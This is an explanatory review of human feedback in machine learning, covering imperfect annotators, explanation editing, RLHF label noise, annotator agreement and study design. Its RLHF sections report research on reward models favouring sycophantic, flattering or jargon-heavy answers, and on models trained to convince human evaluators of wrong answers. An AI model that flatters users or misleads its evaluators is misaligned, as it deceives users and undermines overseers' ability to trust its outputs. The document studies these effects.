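Teso and Kersting's learning experiments extended the perfect-oracle assumption from labels to reasons. A program always gave the right label and marked all the irrelevant features in the explanation, but no relevant ones. It could do this for the clothing photos because the researchers had added the patches themselves. In a further test on newsgroup posts, an algorithm had chosen in advance which fifth of the words counted as relevant.

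Teso and Kersting acknowledge in a footnote that real corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially from non-experts, and suggest giving the counterexamples less weight. They did not test this, but simple arithmetic shows the effect it can have.

Suppose the company has 200 labelled complaints. A clerk makes 100 corrections, 20 of them wrong, and the system makes five copies for each. That adds 400 good counterexamples and 100 bad ones, more than the original complaints. If each copy counts for a tenth of a complaint, they amount to 40 good and 10 bad. The original complaints now outweigh the copies, but one in five copies is still bad, and the good copies do less to break the classifier's reliance on "webform".

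Lower weights therefore limit the damage without separating right corrections from wrong ones. For that, the system has to know which corrections to doubt.

An omission does less harm than a wrong correction. If the clerk overlooks "webform", the classifier stays as it was, but if the clerk strikes out a word that matters, the system can add copies with the wrong label. For example, a clerk who doesn't know that people descale kettles might mark "descaling" as irrelevant in the complaint "Descaling made it leak". The system then adds five copies of "Made it leak" with the label "kettle", although nothing in them points to a kettle.

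One way to check is to show the shortened complaint to another clerk and ask which product it concerns. If the clerk can't tell, the deleted word was probably important. This replaces a question about reasons with an ordinary labelling question, though it requires an extra label.

A correct reason can also be too narrow. Dix and colleagues point out that people's explanations are often incomplete and apply only to similar cases. An employer might choose one candidate because of a doctorate and many publications, and another because of industry experience. Dix and colleagues suggest weighting explanations by the person's expertise, which again requires a way to measure it.

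Theorists have begun to drop the perfect-oracle assumption. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) describes an algorithm by Dasgupta and Sabato that learns from feedback on features even if the person sometimes breaks the rules for giving it. The limit on the learner's mistakes depends on how many times the person breaks those rules. Only user studies can determine how often real people would do so.

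### Editing a classifier's vocabulary

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) gave real users direct control over a classifier's reasons through explanatory debugging, in which the system explains its predictions and the user corrects the system by editing those explanations. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into hockey and baseball. It showed every word the classifier used, and users could add words, remove them or change their importance. Raising a word's importance for hockey had the same effect as adding imaginary occurrences of it to the hockey messages.

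The classifier started with ten labelled messages and ten words. Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make it as accurate as possible. Forty of them used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version that showed no explanations and accepted only labels.

| | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added | 34.5 | – |
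| Words removed | 8.2 | – |
| Changes to a word's importance | 18.3 | – |
| Score for understanding the classifier (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| F1 of the classifier people used | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 if the classifier used every word in the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |

EluciDebug users understood the classifier better and trained a better one with fewer actions. People who understood the classifier better tended to get better results, though the correlation was weak (0.28).

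The last row makes the benefit of the corrections less clear. The labels-only classifier could use just ten words at a time, while EluciDebug users added dozens, so part of their lead may have come from a larger vocabulary. Kulesza and colleagues also retrained the classifiers with every word, using only the labels, without the edits. The EluciDebug group then scored 0.87, slightly higher than the 0.85 it had reached with the edits and a limited vocabulary. The labels-only group scored 0.94 after the same half hour of work.

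Editing words is therefore most useful when labels are scarce. If the clerk wants to sort complaints about a product that went on sale yesterday, naming a few words may be the only way to start. Likewise, in the email experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, the words people suggested improved a classifier that had learned from only 16 emails. But if the clerk has thousands of complaints and can label each in a few seconds, labelling more of them may be a better use of time.

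Kulesza and colleagues also warn that users can make predictions worse, so they gave EluciDebug an unlimited undo button. But users can only undo a mistake they notice, and a correction can seem to work on the examples they see while making predictions worse on others.

### Local fixes

Suppose "water" appears in 300 kettle complaints and in five complaints about toasters that got wet. The clerk sees that the classifier has labelled one of the five "kettle", blames "water" and removes it from the classifier's vocabulary. That might fix all five, but it also removes evidence from the 300 kettle complaints, which the clerk isn't looking at.

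In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) tested whether knowledge of machine learning protects people from such mistakes. Twenty-five people who had studied or built machine-learning models worked on a classifier trained on 400 film reviews to tell positive reviews from negative ones. Each person judged 56 words one at a time, and the system removed any word they called irrelevant and retrained the classifier. Before each decision, they could see how keeping or removing the word would affect the F1 score on a separate development set of 100 reviews.

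The average score on the development set rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but it fell from 0.774 to 0.763 on 2,500 other reviews, whose results participants never saw. The fall was not statistically significant, so the study shows that the edits failed to help but doesn't show that they did harm. People watching the development score would have thought they were making steady progress. That set had only 100 reviews, so one or two of them could make a word look useful or harmful.

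Participants relied more on whether a word sounded positive or negative than on its effect on the score. Wu and colleagues then simulated users who relied on either cue, or a mixture of both, with three datasets and three types of classifier. None of these strategies improved the classifiers on average. Edits helped slightly when the system had 500 examples and hurt slightly when it had 5,000.

These results are consistent with the tests with planted patches, because nobody had planted a misleading word in the film reviews. The test reviews also came from the same collection as the training reviews, so a word that predicted the label by coincidence in training would probably do so in testing too. Removing such a word can lower the test score even if it makes the classifier more reliable elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues' newsgroup classifier, for example, did worse on held-out posts but better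 on websites after it lost its misleading cues.

The edits were also hard constraints, so a word that someone rejected disappeared from the whole model. Wu and colleagues suggest that treating feedback as a soft constraint, as Ross and colleagues' penalty does, might limit the damage. But they also cite an experiment by Stumpf and colleagues in which the strength of the constraints made a large difference, and users' suggestions could constrain the classifier too much. In another study they cite, by Das and colleagues, words chosen by ordinary users improved classifiers less than words from a simulated oracle did. Some algorithms that used people's choices did worse than algorithms that ignored them.

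Honeycutt and colleagues gave their textbook classifier a flaw for people to find by reversing the meaning of "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture", so that these words counted as evidence of a history book. People who could replace the classifier's top five words rated those words about as relevant as people who could not (p = 0.619). Because the classifier never learned from feedback, the experiment cannot show whether people's corrections would have removed the flaw.

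### Explanations that ask for a demonstration

A system can tell people which feature it needs to learn more about, instead of asking them to edit its reasons. In May 2026, Merker, Walker and Bobu tried this in *Robots That Know What to Ask* with a robot arm that learned to carry a mug across a table. People taught it by moving the arm themselves, and the system learned from these demonstrations how much weight to give four features: keeping the mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people.

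If the distance to the laptop varies widely between demonstrations, the person may not care about that distance or may have been concentrating on the mug. The method uses this variation to identify features the person may have neglected, names them and asks for new demonstrations. It then treats the new demonstrations mainly as evidence about the named features, and the original ones mainly as evidence about the rest.

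Twelve people taught the robot in three ways. The robot asked for a demonstration without saying why, first showed how it would currently perform the task, or named the feature it needed to learn about. Merker and colleagues measured how much the new demonstrations improved the paths the system preferred, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the worst path and the best. Naming the feature improved the paths by an average of 0.021, while the other two methods made them worse by 0.018 and 0.016.

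The gain depended on how the system weighted the demonstrations. Without the special weighting, naming the feature led to a loss of 0.017, no better than the other methods. When all three methods used the same weighting, their results did not differ significantly. Naming the feature may therefore have helped mainly by letting the system give each demonstration a lot of weight on that feature and very little on the others.

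This is a more promising form of weighting than the one in Teso and Kersting's footnote, because the system doesn't have to guess which feedback to trust, but it does have to ask about the right feature. In the user study, the researchers made sure that it always asked about the right one, and they told participants all four goals beforehand. If the system had named the wrong feature, the weighting would have made it rely on the wrong part of each demonstration.

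Participants also understood the request in two different ways. When the robot reported uncertainty about the distance to the laptop, some people showed it a safe working distance and moved closer than they had with the other methods. Others kept the arm as far away as they could. This distance varied more than twice as much between participants as it did when the robot gave no reason for its request. Merker and colleagues suggest adding a picture of the intended behaviour, but drawing one would require already knowing what the person wants.

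## Human comparisons as training labels for language models

Developers who train chatbots on human feedback usually show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They seldom ask which features of an answer should count. They then train a second program, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, and adjust the chatbot so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

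A reward model is a classifier that labels each pair of answers "first answer is better" or "second answer is better". Wrong labels harm it like any other classifier. They also harm the chatbot trained with it, because training pushes the chatbot towards high-scoring answers, including those the reward model overrates.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Suppose the kettle company adds a chatbot to its website, and a customer asks how to descale a kettle. The reward model gives each of two answers a score, r, and turns the difference into a probability:

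P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1.39 gives 80%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

This formula, the Bradley-Terry model, allows for some human error. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out its assumptions. Every answer has one true value, which each annotator misjudges by some amount. The difference between an annotator's two misjudgements follows the same bell-shaped curve, centred on zero, for every pair. Mistakes are therefore common when two answers are about equally good and become rarer as the gap in value widens. Because the curve is always centred on zero, the model also assumes that annotators have no shared bias towards one type of answer.

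Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) also allowed for careless mistakes in an early system, described in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They asked people to compare clips, one or two seconds long, of simulated robots and video games. Because people sometimes slip even when one clip is clearly better, they assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random. This limits the predicted probability that a person will prefer either clip to 95%. The system also used a form of active learning, selecting the pairs on which several reward models disagreed most, but this made the results worse on some tasks.

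### Random errors

Suppose a share h of the annotators' choices get flipped at random. If p is the probability that an annotator prefers answer A, the probability that the label favours A becomes

(1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p

With p = 0.8 and h = 0.2, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68. Answer A still wins most comparisons, as it does whenever h is below one half, so the order of the two answers does not change.

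The errors make that order harder to detect, but enough data will still reveal it. For a majority vote to pick the more popular answer at least 95% of the time, it needs seven people when p is 0.8 and 19 when p is 0.68. The reward model also learns a smaller gap between the two answers' scores, 0.75 instead of 1.39.

A given flip rate reduces accuracy more when the model has trouble telling good answers from bad ones. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) reports experiments in which accuracy withstood a higher flip rate when the two kinds of answer were well separated. When they were close together, accuracy soon began to fall in proportion to the flip rate.

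### Shared preferences

Now suppose the short answer about descaling is better by 0.5 points, but annotators give long answers an extra point because they look more thorough. The long answer then scores 0.5 points higher and wins 62% of comparisons. Collecting a million more comparisons would only make the 62% estimate more precise. A bias that annotators share can therefore reverse which answer is preferred, whereas random flips can pull the preference towards 50%.

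Training the chatbot then amplifies the bias. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual method, which raises the chatbot's scores while penalising it for moving far from its original behaviour. Under ideal conditions, the method multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(βr) and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher β means that training pushes harder for a high score. If half the chatbot's answers are long at first, and length is all that affects the score, a lead of 0.5 has this effect:

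| β | Share of long answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 62% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 10 | 99% |

A preference that decided 62% of the annotators' choices can therefore end up deciding nearly all of the chatbot's answers.

Shapira and colleagues tested this with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. For each question with a mistaken suggestion from the user, they generated 64 answers that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake. On about 30% to 40% of the questions, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward models scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

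A reward model can also exaggerate a slight preference in its training data. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote answers to make them longer, vaguer, more flattering, more technical or more like a list, while trying to keep everything else the same. Three people judged each pair of answers, with 100 pairs per feature. The models' choices conflicted with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs.

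The exaggeration is clearest for technical jargon. When only one of two answers in the training data contained jargon, annotators slightly favored the one with jargon, choosing it 54.4% of the time. Yet the reward models' choices differed from people's on more than half of the jargon test pairs. Annotators favored lists more strongly, choosing them 65.5% of the time, but the models' preference for lists mostly matched people's.

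Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. This reduced the conflict with human majorities from 39.4% to 32.5% without lowering the models' overall score on a standard test. The method can only correct a bias that someone has already identified.

### Agreement between annotators

Published agreement scores vary widely, partly because some projects calculate them after removing the disagreements. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept every label in two collections of comparisons. In MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, and their agreement was low, with a weighted kappa of 0.268. In the data from *HelpSteer2* (2024), three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, with a kappa of 0.389. Annotators preferred different answers, and more than slightly, in 39% of the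 MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

By contrast, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They recruited specialists, such as people with science degrees for scientific questions, which probably helped. But they also kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs on which even those three differed greatly.

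Such filtering raises agreement even if the labels contain no information. If five people each toss a coin to choose between two answers, at least three must make the same choice, so the three most similar judgements always agree perfectly. The effect was smaller in HelpSteer3, because annotators had six grades of preference and there were not always five annotators, but it still inflated the score. In HelpSteer2, where the project also removed annotators it considered unreliable, filtering raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706.

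Most of the disagreements that Zhang and colleagues examined were not simple mistakes. Length played a part in 38% of those from MultiPref and 44% of those from HelpSteer2, while factual errors and similar faults played a part in 14% and 24%. The standard reward models they trained favoured one answer about as strongly when annotators were split as when they agreed. Conflicting labels can also leave a reward model with little to learn except superficial cues. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led models to rely on features such as text formatting.

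Experts often label pairs differently from crowdworkers, but they also disagree with each other. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the labels that two crowdworkers and two screened experts gave each pair in MultiPref. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the pairs. Jha therefore looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The two groups still gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%. These pairs were probably easier than most, so the groups may differ more on the rest.

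Both sets of labels nevertheless ranked the six chatbots in the same order. Differences on individual pairs can cancel out in an average over thousands of comparisons, but a reward model learns from the individual pairs. Jha expects it to inherit the differences, although the study did not train one.

### Answers that are hard to check

People agree less when an answer takes effort to check. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark errors in text written by language models. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the crowdworkers' agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused a request, which is obvious at a glance, and 0.64 on whether it had made a factual error.

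Confident wording made factual errors harder to spot. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make some answers assertive and others cautious, then compared the crowdworkers' labels with their own for 300 examples. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, and missed more in the assertive answers. By the researchers' labels, cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, but the crowdworkers thought they contained more. The researchers knew what they were testing when they labelled the examples, so their labels were not a neutral standard.

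Evaluators took similar shortcuts in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), where they tended to prefer dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. Long answers also lead to careless mistakes. During checks for *Mind2Web 2* (2025), which tests AI systems that search the web, one evaluator marked a correct response as wrong because they had used the wrong year.

In the best-known experiment on hard-to-check answers, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes the problem worse. They showed 35 people a question about a long text, two possible answers and a model's argument for one of them, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked. The researchers tested small models from 2023 before and after RLHF. For the reading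 task, they used one reward model trained for that task and another trained on general preferences.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong judgements, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

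The models became much more convincing but hardly more accurate. With the task-specific reward, people did worse than if they had tossed a coin.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the training set-up caused much of this. In the reading task, the reward model never received the text, and the model being trained received such a short extract that it lacked the information to answer 86% to 88% of the questions. It could not learn to answer correctly, so it could raise its score only by making its answers more convincing. The programming task had a milder form of the same problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

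When Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the full text, the general reward and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human study, the task-specific version or the programming experiment. They accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead. But the original experiment is now weak evidence that a sound RLHF set-up has this effect.

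This criticism applies less to the figures from before RLHF. People had the text in front of them and still approved over 40% of the wrong answers, because three minutes was too little time to check them. A reward model trained on judgements like these would partly learn what makes an answer look right.

### Training methods that allow for flipped labels

If a developer knows how often labels are flipped, the training process can correct for it. Many developers use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a corrected version of its loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

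corrected loss = [(1 − h) · L(chosen, rejected) − h · L(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2h)

L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary loss, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the label reversed. On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on labels without flips. In the earlier example, the correction recovers the original preference, since (0.68 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.8. At h = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the correction would divide by zero.

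The formula requires the developer to know h and assumes that every label has the same chance of being flipped. It also makes a shared bias worse, because it moves every preference further from 50%, including the wrong ones. If 62% of the labels favour the long answer about descaling and the developer sets h to 0.1, the corrected preference is (0.62 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 65%.

Newer methods estimate which labels to trust. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the chance of a flipped label vary between pairs, and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives doubtful labels less weight. In a test of the second method, researchers flipped 10% to 30% of the labels before training. A reward model then compared the resulting chatbot with one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The reliability-weighted chatbot won 53.4% of comparisons when 10% of the labels were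 flipped and 55.1% when 30% were.

Correcting the flipped labels could at best have made the two chatbots equal, so some of the gain must have had another cause. A competing method, *PLC-DPO* (2026), did about as well, although its corrections hit flipped labels no more often than random corrections would have. A good result in this kind of test therefore does not show that a method can find the wrong labels. The judge was a reward model, which may have its own biases.

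Systematic flips are a harder test. In an experiment in *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the flips depended on answer length, creating a bias towards shorter answers. When at least 20% of the labels were flipped, Dr.DPO, a method designed for noisy labels, did worse than ordinary DPO. The performance of the paper's own method, which does not model the noise, declined more gradually.

Another solution is to use a source of judgement other than the flawed labels. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), the method that performed best with 40% of labels flipped used a separate reward model as a guide. The chatbot then depends on the reward model and would inherit any bias that model has towards long or flattering answers.

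### Modelling the annotators

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on every annotator's label to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range indicates that people are likely to disagree. These models were better than standard reward models at telling disputed pairs of answers from agreed ones. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random disputed pair above a random agreed one, was 0.16 higher. A developer could use them to avoid training a chatbot to satisfy only one side of a disagreement.

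Predicting what each person would say, as jury learning does for toxic comments, requires knowing who gave each label. Jha considered four datasets for comparing groups of annotators and had to reject two. One had only one annotator per conversation, and the other had published combined scores without the annotators' identities.

The perfect-oracle assumption also requires people to have stable preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 cases. They did so in 73.9% of cases where they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better".

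This inconsistency limits how well any model could predict people's choices. Suppose a person picks their usual favourite with probability q each time, independently. They repeat their choice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. Even a perfect model of that person would correctly predict only 80% of their choices. With so few people and comparisons, the true limit could be several percentage points higher or lower.

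In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that inconsistent annotators lean in a particular direction rather than just adding random noise. A consistency check also misses annotators who read the question differently, for instance if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

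### Critiques written by AI

Annotators may judge difficult answers better if an AI system first points out possible flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier study in which people found about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could see a model's critiques.

Reviewing an answer can also be easier than producing one. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), people were less accurate than AI systems at solving exam questions. But when they reviewed one model's answers to maths problems, they were right 53.1% of the time, compared with 46.1% for the model. When they judged a critique of an answer, their accuracy rose to 56.3%. They tended to become more confident at each stage, though they were still wrong over 40% of the time at the last one.

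A critique can also anchor the people who read it, as a suggested label does. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four ratings were much closer together than the original reviewers' ratings, but the trial can't show whether they were more accurate.

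To test whether critiques help, a developer needs answers with known flaws, so that they can count how many of the flaws people find with and without critiques. FindTheFlaws provides a collection of such answers with the errors marked.

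## Evaluating a learning system that has a person in it

Researchers usually test a classifier on a fixed set of labelled examples held out of training. With an interactive system, this measures the model that one person produced, and another person would have produced a different one. Suppose two clerks search for the first unsafe toaster, both starting with toaster 500. If one answers "yes" and the other "no", the learner next shows toaster 250 to one clerk and toaster 750 to the other, and the two searches have no photos in common after that.

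Researchers therefore can't compare two runs question by question, and even the share of correct labels can mislead them. Suppose Ann and Ben each train their own complaint sorter:

| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on unclear complaints | 30% | 35% |
| Errors on other complaints | 2% | 4% |
| Share of questions about unclear complaints | 70% | 40% |
| Errors overall | 21.6% | 16.4% |

Ann is better at both kinds of complaint but makes more mistakes overall, because her sorter sends her a larger share of hard ones. This may be because her early answers were good, so the sorter no longer needs her answers on easy complaints. To compare the two clerks fairly, the company would have to give them some of the same complaints.

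### What each design can show

Most researchers avoid this problem by leaving people out of their experiments. *The Speed-up Factor* (Kath, Gouvêa and Sonntag, 2026) reviewed 306 papers from 2017 to 2024 that tested rules for choosing questions. The usual method was to take a labelled dataset, hide the labels and reveal each one when the rule selected that example. All 306 papers measured the model's performance, 57 measured computing time and seven counted how many positive examples the rule found. The review lists no measure of the annotator's work.

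| Who answers | What the design can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A program that returns gold labels | How selection rules compare when answers match the gold labels | Human error, effort and skipped questions |
| A program that flips some gold labels | How much harm a chosen pattern of errors does | Whether people make errors in that pattern |
| Recorded labels from people | How methods cope with real errors, including shared ones | Effects of the display and of the order of questions |
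| A language model playing the user | How a system behaves over many repeatable conversations | Whether people would behave the same way |
| People, live | How the person and the model change each other | Effects too small or too slow for the study to detect |

Gold-label simulations are the cheapest way to compare two selection rules under identical conditions. But *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (Margatina and Aletras, 2023) points out that these simulations treat every example as equally quick to label.

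Simulations could also understate or overstate the benefit of active learning. Cleaning has often removed odd or disputed examples from published datasets, so a random sample may be almost as useful as a chosen one, which would understate the benefit. Simulations may overstate it when researchers start with an equal number of examples from each class, as they often do, because they could not arrange this in a real project without already knowing the labels. Margatina and Aletras hypothesize that simulations more often understate the benefit.

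Replaying recorded labels includes real human mistakes, but each label is someone's answer to a particular display. If that display showed only the complaint, the replay returns the same label even when the new system would have filled in "kettle", so it can't reveal anchoring. It also returns the same label whether the complaint comes first or last in a session.

A live study can regain some comparability by pairing participants. Ann could work with a sorter that chooses questions based on her answers, while Ben answers the same questions in the same order without seeing any predictions. Any difference between their labels could then not be due to the questions, and differences in the clerks' skill would average out over many pairs. But Ben's answers would not affect which questions he was asked, so his sorter would not be a fair test of the whole loop.

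### How many people a live study needs

Live studies are often too small to detect the effects they look for. To compare the averages of two groups, researchers need about this many people in each:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting the difference (its power).

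With 12 people per group, the formula gives d = 2.80 × √(2/12), or 1.14 standard deviations. The exact calculation for small groups raises this to about 1.2. To detect a difference of half a standard deviation, each group needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.25, or 63 people, by the formula and 64 by the exact calculation.

| True difference, in standard deviations | People per group |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 26 |
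| 0.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 394 |

Ghai and colleagues' study had 12 people per display, and each person answered 20 questions. Chance alone gives each person's score a standard deviation of 11 percentage points, so the study could reliably detect only differences between displays of about 13 points or more. The largest difference it found for the same model was 4.6 points. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 90 people per display, even if everyone were equally skilled.

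Small studies also exaggerate the effects they find. With 12 people per group, a difference has to reach about 0.85 standard deviations to be significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, every significant result in the right direction overstates it by at least about 70%.

Asking each person more questions reduces the number of people needed, but only up to a point. Suppose people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Detecting a 4.6-point difference then takes about 140 people per group with 20 questions each, or about 70 with 80 questions each. Even unlimited questions would not remove the variation in skill between people, and longer sessions tire them.

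Another option is to have everyone use both displays. If people's scores on the two displays have a correlation of 0.5, detecting a difference of half a standard deviation takes 34 people in total instead of 128. But a clerk who has spent an hour reading a sorter's predictions may bring what they learned, and their opinion of the sorter, to the hour without predictions. Varying the order does not fully solve this if one display has a more lasting effect than the other.

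### Language models in place of users

A program that behaved like a person would make large studies cheap. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, say that such a program should act as real users do in the same situation, vary in the ways they do, and change its behaviour as it gains experience with the system. The last requirement is especially important in interactive learning, where people's trust and habits can change from round to round.

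Language models have so far fallen short of these requirements. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on τ-bench, a test in which an AI agent handles customer-service requests for an airline and a shop. People and simulators had the same 165 tasks and the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

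The simulators made the agent's work easier by being polite, patient and well organised. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of the messages people wrote. Simulators also tended to give all the details at once, while people left things out and complained when the agent made a mistake.

The simulators' ratings were also too generous. GPT-5.1 overrated how human the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale and the agent's overall quality by 18%. It rated task completion slightly lower than people did, so its bias depended on the question.

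*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 user simulators with real users of AI assistants, using 5,000 conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. A language model described how the user behaved in each conversation, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into 500 groups. The researchers measured how differently real and simulated users were spread over these groups, on a scale where 0 means no difference.

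| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Real users compared with other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| HumanLM-opinion, trained to imitate users | 0.247 | 0.531 |

In coding, even the closest simulator differed from real users about nine times as much as real users differed from each other, and in writing about 20 times as much. UserLM-8b's results may overstate its similarity to real users, because its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Most simulators behaved like one another, so adding more of them may bring little variety, but combining two with different habits brought the mixture closer to real users.

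A simulator that resembles users in one task may not do so in another. HumanLM-opinion was among the closest matches for coding but scored lowest of the 16 simulators in Zhou and colleagues' main results. Both studies used models that newer ones have surpassed, so the size of the gap may have changed. But generally more capable models were not reliably better simulators in either study.

Neither study tested labelling. Part of the gap may disappear there, because politeness hardly matters when the only possible answers are "kettle" and "toaster". But a simulated annotator that never gets bored, always answers and knows more than the clerk would probably still make a learner look better than it is. To stand in for clerks, a simulated annotator would also have to mislabel the same complaints as they do and be swayed as much by a displayed prediction.

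Researchers could test this by giving people and the simulator the same complaints, some with predictions and some without, and comparing their answers. Zhou and colleagues similarly recommend running the broad comparison with simulators, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

### Choosing what to measure

Researchers could judge the complaint sorter by its accuracy, the accuracy of the labels it collects, or the cost of collecting them. They could also measure how well the clerks understand it, how much they trust it and how satisfied they are with it. A system can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

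Even cost depends on the unit. Kath and colleagues propose a measure called the speed-up factor, the number of labels a selection rule needs divided by the number random selection needs for the same performance. In a simple version, researchers fit this curve to each method's results:

performance after x labels = a × (1 − exp(−x / b))

Both methods have the same final level a, and b measures how slowly each one approaches it. The speed-up factor is the selection rule's b divided by random selection's b. If uncertainty sampling needs 300 labels where random selection needs 400, the factor is 0.75. But if each complaint chosen by uncertainty sampling takes a minute to label and each random one takes 40 seconds, the clerk works for five hours with uncertainty sampling and about four and a half with random selection.

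The factor also assumes that all methods reach the same performance once every example has a label. This holds in a simulation, where each example has one fixed label. A person's label can depend on the display and on how tired the person is, so two methods may end up with different labels for the same complaints.

People's opinions are a poor substitute for tests of what they can do. In Baer and colleagues' study, for example, many people who did little better than guessing said they understood the AI. A test can mislead as well if its task differs from the real one. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation for explanations:

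- Application-grounded: people do the real task, such as clerks sorting real complaints.
- Human-grounded: people do a simpler task, such as forward simulation.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as how few words an explanation uses.

The cheaper levels of evaluation are useful only if their results predict those of the real task. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photos of 24 meals and a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. In a proxy task, 183 people predicted whether the AI would classify a meal's fat content as above a given percentage. In the actual task, another 102 people judged the fat content themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The AI's explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the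 ingredients it had recognised.

| | Similar meals | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred in the proxy task | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred in the actual task | 37% | 63% |
| Correct in the proxy task | 64% | 64% |
| Correct in the actual task when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct in the actual task when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

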